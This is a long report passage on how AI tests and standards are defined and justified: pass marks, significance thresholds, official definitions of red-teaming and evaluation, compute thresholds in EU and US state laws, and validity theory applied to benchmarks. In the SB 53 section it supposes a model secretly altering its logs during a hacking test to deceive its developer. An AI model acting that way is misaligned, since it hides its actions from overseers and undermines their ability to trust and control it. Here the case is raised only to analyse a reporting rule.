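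Pass marks can be hard to recognise, because a committee could decide a result through the number of attempts it specifies while presenting that number as a technical detail. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in exactly 2% of independent attempts, and a standard fails any model with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in the specified number of attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 49.7% for 34 attempts and 50.7% for 35, so the model passes if the standard specifies 34 attempts and fails if it specifies 35.

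### The dispute over 0.05

The most familiar convention in statistics, the threshold for statistical significance, does not fit neatly under any of these headings. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed a *p*-value limit of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. As Coles (2019) summarises their reasoning, a *p*-value near 0.05 is often weak evidence for an effect, and may even favour the absence of one if most tested hypotheses are wrong. According to *Redefine or Justify?*, journals would still publish results between 0.005 and 0.05 under the proposal, but authors would stop calling them significant.

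Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect 80% of real effects at the 0.05 level. They will make 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36% of their discoveries will be false. If they lower the threshold to 0.005 and keep the same sample size, they will make about 50 true discoveries and four or five false ones, so about 8% will be false. But they will miss about 30 real effects that they would have found at 0.05, and they would need samples about 70% larger to find those too.

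Daniel Lakens and colleagues replied in *Justify your alpha* (2018) that researchers should choose a significance threshold for each study and give their reasons. Live Free or Dichotomize's *Commentary and follow up to p&lt;0.005 suggestion* (2017) notes that others wanted to drop significance testing altogether.

The dispute is hard to settle because the 0.05 level combines a convention, an empirical claim and a value judgment. As a shared default, it stops researchers from picking a threshold after they have seen their results, and 0.04 would do that equally well. It also rests on beliefs about how many published findings are false, which replication studies can correct. Finally, it reflects a judgment about how many real effects researchers should miss to avoid a false one.

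In AI testing, a stricter significance level can favour the developer. A company studying whether its model helps novices carry out cyberattacks may hope to find no effect. If the significance level fell to 0.005 and the number of participants stayed the same, more of the dangerous models would appear harmless. Letting testers justify their own significance level is also risky if they work for the company, although publishing the level before the study would reduce that risk.

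### Three questions for a codified provision

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any provision in a guideline, code or standard. The questions are this report's own, not Lewis's or Chang's.

1. Would another choice have served as well?
2. Could evidence show the provision wrong, and would that evidence reach the text?
3. Would people with no stake in the outcome agree on it?

| Provision | Would another choice have served as well? | Could evidence show it wrong? | Would disinterested people agree? |
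|---|---|---|---|
| Report a 95% confidence interval | Yes, 90% or 99% would do | No, though evidence can show that a formula for the interval is faulty | Yes, since all they need is a common level |
| Give the model 50 attempts | Only if the results barely change | Yes, if real attackers try far more or far less often | On several attempts, yes; on exactly 50, perhaps not |
| Fail a model that succeeds in more than 1% of attempts | No, a different limit would fail different models | Only in part: evidence can show what harm the limit allows, but not how much is acceptable | Probably not |

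The first question must cover everyone the provision affects. The firms in Lewis's example might truthfully say that another pricing rule would have served them just as well, but their customers would still have reason to object. If an alternative would have served outsiders just as well too, a committee vote is a good way to choose.

The second question has two halves because a mistake can be obvious to researchers and still remain in an official document. If a standard names a benchmark and someone finds wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key, the discovery helps only if somebody has the duty and the power to revise the standard. A vague provision has the opposite defect: nobody would have grounds to correct "testers should make an adequate effort", because no experiment could show that it is wrong.

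Everyone has some stake in whether AI helps criminals, so the third question needs a substitute for perfect neutrality. One could ask what people would accept if they did not know whether they would be the developer or the owner of the network under attack. If they would all want repeated attempts, a company's objection to the cost is a poor reason to delete the requirement. If they saw the same evidence and still disagreed about the 1% limit, a government accountable to the public would have a better claim to settle it than a committee of experts, provided it presented the number as a decision rather than a scientific finding.

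### Are all standards conventions?

A sceptic could object that science is full of conventions too, which would make the contrast between science and convention empty. Henri Poincaré held that the axioms of geometry are conventions. Ernst Mach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, thought there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard. More recently, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argued that "almost everything is at least a little conventional".

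O'Connor's point is that conventions differ in degree, and a difference of degree can still be large. Poincaré also thought that experiments guide the choice of axioms. Even on Mach's view, a choice of standard leaves most facts open. Once people had chosen mercury and fixed its readings at 0 and 100 degrees, they could not choose what an alcohol thermometer would read when the mercury stood at 50. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac replies directly to those who infer from Chang's loops that measurement reveals no facts independent of human interests. He argues that successful measurement gives limited but true knowledge of stable "fixed points".

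The objection is right that nobody can sort whole documents, or even whole clauses, into science and convention. The sorting can also change over time. W. V. Quine called conventionality "a passing trait", and Hilary Putnam gave the example of kinetic energy, which Newtonian physicists defined as half the mass times the speed squared. Einstein's physics later made that definition false. Likewise, if a committee requires 50 attempts because the number is round, that requirement could later become a claim that evidence supports or refutes.

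## Official definitions of red-teaming, evaluation and frontier model

Even if a definition is only a convention, its wording in a law or guideline can decide what a company has to do. A company needs to know whether a red-teaming requirement covers its model and, if so, which tests qualify.

### Red-teaming and evaluation

Computer security had red teams long before AI did. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, most traditional definitions, including NIST's, centre on imitating an attacker to test an organisation's defences. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), used the term more broadly. Under its definition, red teams "most often" adopt adversarial methods but don't have to, and the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs as well as security holes. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical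 hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) described an even looser use, which covered any programme that let people try prompts to see which might produce bad results.

In April 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) registered a project for a technical specification on red-teaming, TS 42119-7. The specification will include definitions, according to its published scope, which contains none itself. The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describes red-teaming only to exclude it, but does define evaluation. The EU code of practice also defines evaluation, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

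| Term | Text and date | Wording | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team (security) | NIST's definition | In substance, people who imitate an attacker to test an organisation's defences | Binds nobody |
| AI red-teaming | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Red teaming | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, registered April 2025 | Definitions to follow; the scope covers "all types of AI systems" | Project for a voluntary specification |
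| Red-team testing | Network guidance, 2026 | "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities" | Voluntary |
| Model evaluation | EU code, July 2025 | "a systemic risk assessment technique", for use at any stage of the assessment | Voluntary; signatories commit themselves to it |
| Evaluation | Network guidance, 2026 | "A set of tasks presented to a model" | Voluntary |

The EU code defines an evaluation by its purpose, while the Network defines it by its form, so a test of French grammar is an evaluation only under the Network's definition. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that others call such a test a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

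Suppose a program sends a model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and counts the refusals. The test is structured and could reveal a flaw, so it is red-teaming under the 2023 order. It does not fit the older security meaning of the term well, because a real attacker would do more than ask. The Network still treats refusal tests as an automated form of red-teaming, but leaves them out of its guidance. The test is also an evaluation under the Network's glossary, because it consists of tasks for a model, and under the EU code if the company runs it to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

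A network engineer might instead use the model in her ordinary work for a week and note where it helps and where it fails, without trying to trick it. The 2023 wording covers her week if she follows a plan for finding flaws, but probably not if she just does her job. Neither NIST's security definition nor the Network's "adversarial probing" fits in either case. The EU wording fits if the company uses her notes to assess a systemic risk. It is less clear whether the Network counts her week as an evaluation. The glossary seems to exclude it, because she has no set of tasks, only whatever comes up that week. But the guidance lists "expert capability assessment" among the evaluations it does not cover, which suggests that such work is still an evaluation.

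A study that compares novices with and without the model is also hard to classify. It is not an evaluation under the Network's glossary, because the tasks go to people rather than the model, although the Network's list of exclusions again calls it one. A lawyer could argue that it is red-teaming under the 2023 order, which mentions "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system", but few researchers would use the word that way. Only the EU wording clearly covers the study.

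Under the 2023 wording, a company that said it had red-teamed its model might have done any of these things. A reader would need to know which, because a model that refuses every request in the first test could still help a novice who phrases the request differently.

No experiment could show which definition is right. Each could become a convention in Lewis's sense, but the official bodies don't yet share a definition of either word. TS 42119-7 could supply a common definition of red-teaming, which would work well enough if testers also described what they did.

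California's SB 53, the first of three state laws on frontier AI, defines neither red-teaming nor evaluation, yet one of its reporting rules depends on what counts as an evaluation. The law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Suppose a model secretly alters its logs during a hacking test. Almost anyone would call the test an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception seems not to apply. If an engineer had instead spent a week watching the model for deception, the company would have to decide whether that was an evaluation at all.

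### Which models count as frontier models

Laws on frontier models avoid much of this difficulty by using training compute, the number of operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

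The EU's AI Act defines the category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". The core requirement is that the risk be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the chairs who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, but a provider can contest this.

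The three American states define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all use this test. All three count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as for the original run. They put heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

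California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives it the same start date as New York's law.

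| Text | Category | Compute test | Other test | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> | Capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models | Binding; new models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | Binding since January 2026 |
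| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | The same revenue test | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | The same revenue test | Binding from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Covered frontier model | None | Score on a classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary for developers |

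The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations only if its compute had also cost more than $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered smaller models trained on such a model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if their compute had cost more than $5 million. The amended text no longer mentions distillation. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

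### One model under four laws

A company that trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in 2027 would use about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the company offered the model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, EU law would presume that the model poses systemic risk and require the company to evaluate it, but the model would not count as a frontier model in any of the three states.

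The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which takes another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. All three states now count the model as a frontier model. If the company had planned this from the start, it was already a frontier developer when it began training. It must publish a short report on the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. It does not have to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessment, because its revenue is below $500 million. If revenue rises to $600 million in 2028, those duties begin in 2029.

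A second company might fine-tune the finished model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that firms that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York. Fine-tuning goes a little further because it changes the model, but the second company also appears to be exempt, since the state definitions require the developer itself to have used, or meant to use, the full amount of compute.

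The revenue test measures whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its model is. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could train the largest model in the world without counting as a large developer. California would require it to publish the languages the model supports, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Why legislators chose compute

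The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can know before training ends whether it will cross the line. A company has to plan the size of its model, the amount of data and the machine time, and it can calculate the compute from those figures. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until a version of it exists. Knowing early matters for duties that apply during development, such as protecting the model from theft. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can determine their status before they begin to train, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

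A threshold also exempts companies with smaller models. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly (2025) describes SB 53 as targeting developers who use "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

Definitions based on capability are closer to what legislators fear, but applying them requires testing the model. Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as automated hacking, and included models that someone could easily modify to perform them. A developer that made little effort to elicit these capabilities could sincerely conclude that its model fell outside the definition. The order's reporting duties relied on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Illinois's threshold mirrors, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.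 President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes, but the number remains in state law.

Trump's own order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), returned to defining them by capability. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises that the director of the National Security Agency, not NIST, makes the determination. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that the order leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined, so the classified process will apparently determine what the term means. The order could cover a small model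 that is unusually good at hacking, even if the model meets none of the compute thresholds. But its developer would have to ask the government whether the model was covered, and no outside researcher could check the answer.

### What compute misses, and how the line drifts

Training compute is a poor guide to ability when training methods improve. If better data and algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, far below the line in the three states. After a little over three years it would fall below the EU's line too, but it would be just as able to help an attacker. Distillation can have the same effect more quickly, which gave New York's original version an advantage over the law that replaced it.

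The thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model. A user who pays for a hundred attempts at a practice network instead of one has a much better chance of success, but the training compute stays the same. Longer reasoning before each answer can also improve results. The Network's guidance cites UK AISI work that found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger budgets. Signatories to the EU code are asked to consider the compute available at run time when they assess a model, but the presumption that brings a model under the rules depends only on training compute.

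The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows as computing power becomes cheaper. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, a threshold equal to today's largest run would be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter raised this problem in July 2025, on the day the Commission published the text. They had drafted the text assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They wrote that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

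The warning matters for the code's legitimacy, even though hundreds of models could come from far fewer providers. The drafters had a few very rich companies in mind when they decided how much testing to ask for, so a mid-sized firm could reasonably object that nobody had considered whether it could do as much. The presumption would also depart from the Act's definition, because hundreds of models can't all be among the most advanced. The chairs suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, adding measures other than compute, or announcing that the Commission would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

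These weaknesses do less damage if the compute threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Doctors may similarly offer a screening test to everyone over 50 without believing that illness begins at that age. A threshold used this way can include some harmless models, which are then tested unnecessarily. The threshold is much harder to defend when people treat models below it as safe, and the developers of those models may have no legal duty to check whether they are.

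A round number such as 10<sup>26</sup> is partly a convention, and lawmakers could have chosen 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> without making the law noticeably better or worse. But the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the American states' is too large to treat as mere convention, because it determines whether a company like the one in the example has to evaluate its model. SB 53 gives no reason for setting its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

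From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions in light of the scientific literature and accepted standards, and the legislature then decides. New York and Illinois also plan annual reports that can recommend changes to their laws, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. However, California's SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which would usually mean raising the threshold as models grow. A higher threshold would exclude more models behind the frontier, which the legislators wrote may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

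## Validity, and the precedent of the standards for psychological testing

A test can meet the legal definition of an evaluation without measuring what worried the lawmakers. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call the unobservable ability or tendency behind a score a construct, and they define validity as the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of the score. Their professional bodies have published standards for tests since 1954, and regulators later borrowed from those standards.

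### From four types of validity to one

Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recall that the committee, on which both had served, had to distinguish four types of validity before it could make coherent recommendations:

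- Predictive validity: the scores forecast a later result. An airline could test applicants for pilot training and see who qualifies.
- Concurrent validity: the scores match another measure from about the same time, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis.
- Content validity: the questions are a fair sample of the subject, as in a good school examination.
- Construct validity: the scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts.

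A study of predictive or concurrent validity needs a criterion, an independent measure to compare with the test. Construct validity is for cases where no criterion is good enough. A psychologist who writes an anxiety questionnaire has no perfect measure of anxiety to check it against, much as the makers of early thermometers had no perfect measure of temperature. But she can derive predictions from a theory of anxiety. Scores should rise before an examination, for example, and people in treatment for panic attacks should score higher than others. Each correct prediction supports both the questionnaire and the theory. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the questionnaire, the theory or the way she ran the study, and she needs more studies to find out which.

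Writing the standards for psychological testing helped to produce the science. The committee introduced construct validity because it needed a heading for tests that fitted none of its other headings, and Cronbach and Meehl published the full theory a year later.

The American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) issued their own recommendations in 1955. They and the American Psychological Association (APA) then produced joint editions in 1966, 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014, according to the three bodies' *History of the Standards*.

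Over these decades psychologists stopped treating the types of validity as separate. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service made the fullest argument, in 1989, that they are different kinds of evidence for a single judgment. On his view, evidence can support only a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, so no test is valid in itself. An arithmetic test may show which children can add but be a poor guide to which of them should skip a year. Messick also described two general faults. A test may leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as a multiple-choice test of hacking leaves out patience and improvisation. Its scores may also depend on something irrelevant, such as skill at putting answers into the required file format.

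Messick's approach has no obvious stopping point, since a tester can always collect more evidence. Michael Kane proposed from 1992 onwards that testers set out the argument from score to conclusion and check each step. Suppose a model answers 30% of 200 questions about software flaws correctly, and its developer concludes that the model is safe to release. The argument has four steps:

1. **Scoring.** The answer key is right, and the marking program applied it correctly.
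2. **Generalisation.** The model would score about 30% on other questions of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation.** A model with such a score could give little help to someone attacking a real network.
4. **Decision.** The remaining risk is low enough to accept.

Statistics can support the generalisation. If the questions are a random sample, the model's score on all such questions probably lies between 24% and 37%. But a thousand more questions would not support the extrapolation, which needs evidence from practice networks or from people who use the model. The decision also needs a pass mark.

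The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* follows Messick in tying validity to the interpretations and uses of test scores, and treats validation as building an argument, as Kane does. The textbook *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* describes the Standards as "widely considered" among the most authoritative sources in the field. Their position is mainstream, but theorists still disagree about validity. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. That definition would leave out uses and consequences.

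### Five sources of evidence, applied to a mathematics benchmark

The 2014 Standards list five sources of validity evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021, shows how each would apply to an AI benchmark. A program checks whether the model's final answer exactly matches the key. People often cite the scores as a measure of reasoning.

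To judge test content, a reviewer asks whether the items cover the construct. GSM8K's problem writers started from varied prompts, and people checked the results, so the content suits the claim that a model can solve such problems. It gives little support for a claim about reasoning in general, since the set contains no faulty proofs or legal arguments. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar verdict. It also warns about benchmarks that reuse exams students take without calculators. Examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how it copes with larger numbers.

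Evidence on response processes concerns how the test-taker arrives at an answer. Psychologists can gather it by asking people to think aloud. A model may remember a problem from its training data, which researchers call contamination. Models performed significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to GSM8K's, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. A model's written working is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have reached the answer another way.

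Internal structure is the pattern of right and wrong answers across items. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. If these are separate abilities, two models with the same total score may have different weaknesses. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires. A tester could then see whether a model fails mainly on the problems that are hard to read.

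Scores should also relate to other variables as expected, agreeing with other good tests of mathematical reasoning (convergent evidence) and not following things unrelated to it (discriminant evidence). Some mathematics benchmarks fail the second check. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, cite work in which scores correlated with how often particular numbers occurred in the training data. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

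Consequences are the most disputed source of validity evidence. Suppose schools choose a tutoring program by its GSM8K score and end up with one that gets every answer right but can't explain any of them. Under the Standards, this counts against using the score to choose a tutor, because the harm comes from something the test doesn't measure. If a school instead dismissed its mathematics teachers after an accurate result, critics could object to the decision without faulting the test.

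The Standards don't specify how many of these sources a tester must consult, and they leave the amount of evidence to professional judgment. No one enforces them either. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid (2019)* argues that, more than sixty years after the first recommendations, psychologists still haven't properly validated most of the measures they publish. It adds that even a replicable finding may be wrong if the measure behind it lacks construct validity.

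### How a regulator fixed the science of 1978

American employment law gave one stage of validity theory more force. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude and IQ tests for its best-paid departments. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet these requirements (Paretti, 2025, *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*). The Court held that an employer can't use such a test without a business necessity, even if it never meant to discriminate.

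In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a test that puts a racial, ethnic or sex group at a disadvantage is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it with a criterion-related study (a category that covers both predictive and concurrent studies), a content study or a construct study.

The three types of validity in the Guidelines matched the profession's 1974 Standards. The 1985 edition of the Standards treated them as categories of evidence for one concept, and the 1999 edition introduced the five sources of validity evidence, but the Guidelines kept the old scheme. Their drafters had foreseen the problem, since one clause commits the agencies to evaluating new strategies for showing validity as psychologists accept them, but it doesn't require anyone to revise the text.

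The old headings did limited damage, because an employer could still file modern evidence under them, but they affected which evidence was enough. The Guidelines rule out content studies for tests of traits such as intelligence or leadership, but allow them for samples of actual work. If a company asked candidates to run a mock meeting, the company and a rejected candidate had reason to argue over whether the exercise tested leadership or sampled the job. A psychologist following the newer Standards would ask what all the evidence together showed about the candidates.

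The federal government is now abandoning the Guidelines on constitutional grounds, not because validity theory has changed. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found them unconstitutional in its June 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The opinion argues that the Guidelines expose employers to liability for unequal results regardless of intent, and so pressure them to make decisions based on race. Under its interpretation, aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The opinion states the executive branch's position and does not bind the courts.

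Other agencies soon acted on it. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from civil service rules in July, and the Labor Department rescinded its own version effective 26 October. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose version covers private employers, sent the White House a final rule to review on 16 October. The rule would withdraw the parts on adverse impact and validation, probably from January 2027. The EEOC did not appear to have published it by 26 November, so the Guidelines remained in effect for private employers.

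Title VII, the 1964 statute that the Court interpreted in *Griggs*, still requires employers to show that a test with unequal effects is job-related. Workers can still sue, and courts may still find the validation principles persuasive. But employers would lose the official instructions for showing that a test is job-related. The government left an outdated account of validity in place for about forty years, then chose to withdraw it over a constitutional question that research on validity could not answer.

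### The four-fifths rule

The Guidelines also contain a numerical test for adverse impact. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

| Applicants in each group | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio of rates | Result | How often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large |
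|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) | 0.75 | Fails | About 53% of the time |
| 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 5,400 (54%) | 0.90 | Passes | Less than once in a trillion times |

In the small company, 21 of 40 applicants get jobs, and only an 11 to 10 split between the two groups satisfies the rule. If the employer drew the 21 names from a hat, one group would get at least three more jobs than the other, and the company would fail the rule, about 53% of the time.

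In the large company, the difference has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 0.7 percentage points. The actual difference is six points, more than eight times as large. Group B missed out on 600 jobs because of something other than chance, but the employer passes.

The four-fifths rule goes wrong because it uses only the ratio of the two rates and ignores the number of people behind them. The Guidelines correct for this by providing that a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and that a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. An auditor who reports only the ratio omits this correction. The problem could also affect AI hiring tools, since the National Law Review notes that some vendors' bias audits may rely on the rule.

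A significance test can show that group B's disadvantage is real, but not whether six points is too much. That judgment still requires a pass mark, such as the 80% line.

### What validity theory finds in AI tests

Researchers have recently begun to apply this body of theory to AI on a large scale. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 and a language model screened out most of the rest, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper. Among their findings:

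- 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12% took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27% did so in part.
- 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
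- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

The review shows what authors wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper never discusses validity. The judgments are also somewhat uncertain. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The low use of statistics is harder to discount, because readers need those figures to judge whether one model is better than another or just scored higher by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

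Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, such as defining the phenomenon, measuring only that phenomenon, checking for contamination and analysing errors. The lead author drafted them from the reviews, and several co-authors refined them over five meetings. Measurement theory supports the recommendations well, but the study did not test whether benchmarks that follow them predict real performance better. UK AISI is among the authors' institutions, so one of the bodies that write official guidance also contributed to this research.

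Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, propose a framework but present no new data. They argue that AI researchers tend to jump from a vague idea straight to a test. Their framework, adapted from one in political science, separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things a tester can observe. The measurement instruments are the procedures and tools for observing those things, and the measurements are the results.

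Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might first choose the groups, then define demeaning text by particular patterns, such as comparing people to animals or diseases. It would then write instructions for the people who count these patterns in a model's output. The researchers found in their own work that a definition had left out calling disabled people "inspirational", which disabled people consider demeaning.

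They then list seven ways to question the result, most of them familiar from psychology, and apply them to both the definition and the instruments. If the scores look wrong, the team may have defined the concept badly or counted badly. It can often tell which by keeping the definition and changing the instrument. If two sets of annotators and a trained classifier agree, the counting is probably sound and the team should re-examine the definition.

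This separation helps a standards committee see who should decide what. The people a test affects have good reason to help decide what "demeaning" should cover, and a vote or a compromise may be a fair way to settle that. Whether the annotators apply the definition consistently is an empirical question. A committee that names only a benchmark in its standard settles both questions at once, without telling outsiders which definition they have accepted.

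Wallach and colleagues consider the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everybody already uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough because people use AI systems in so many settings. Their reply is stronger for high-stakes uses than for a laboratory comparing two versions of its own model. They concede that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, and they ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher.

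### Where the precedent fails

Psychologists and educational researchers wrote the testing standards for their own profession, though this did not exclude commercial interests. Camara (2014), who presented the latest edition in *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, sat on the committee that managed the revision and worked for ACT, which sells a college admission test. But the drafters shared a training in measurement, so their agreement comes closer to Miller's conditions for a knowledge-based consensus than a vote among engineers, lawyers and trade unionists does. The American agencies of 1978 could also copy a scheme that the profession had debated for two decades. AI regulators have no equivalent, and the bodies that advise them are often working out the methods as they write.

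The statistical evidence is also harder to transfer. Psychologists rely heavily on correlations across hundreds of people. There are far fewer leading AI models, and many share training data or descend from the same earlier model, so fifty models may provide much less evidence than fifty people would. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on a spelling test may rise and fall with scores on a hacking test, though the skills have little in common. This makes discriminant evidence hard to obtain.

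Tests for people also depend on facts about people. Someone who passes a medical licensing examination can usually question a patient, because medical students learn to do both. A model may have learned the textbook answers without learning how to question a patient. Examiners seldom ask a person the same question in several wordings, but a small change of wording can change a model's answer. For these reasons, Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving human tests to AI systems. In other ways, models are easier to study than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, or change a single word to see how the answer changes.

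Unlike a person cramming for a test, a model can take in the entire answer key during training. Bean and colleagues consider this contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers can also fit their models to a benchmark without training on its questions, by keeping whichever methods raise the score. Evidence of validity can therefore go out of date. Results from 2021 may show that GSM8K measured arithmetic problem-solving in the models of that time, but not that it does so in models whose training data include the problems and years of discussion about them. A standard that named a particular benchmark would give companies another reason to train for it.

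## NIST's recommended practices for testing language models

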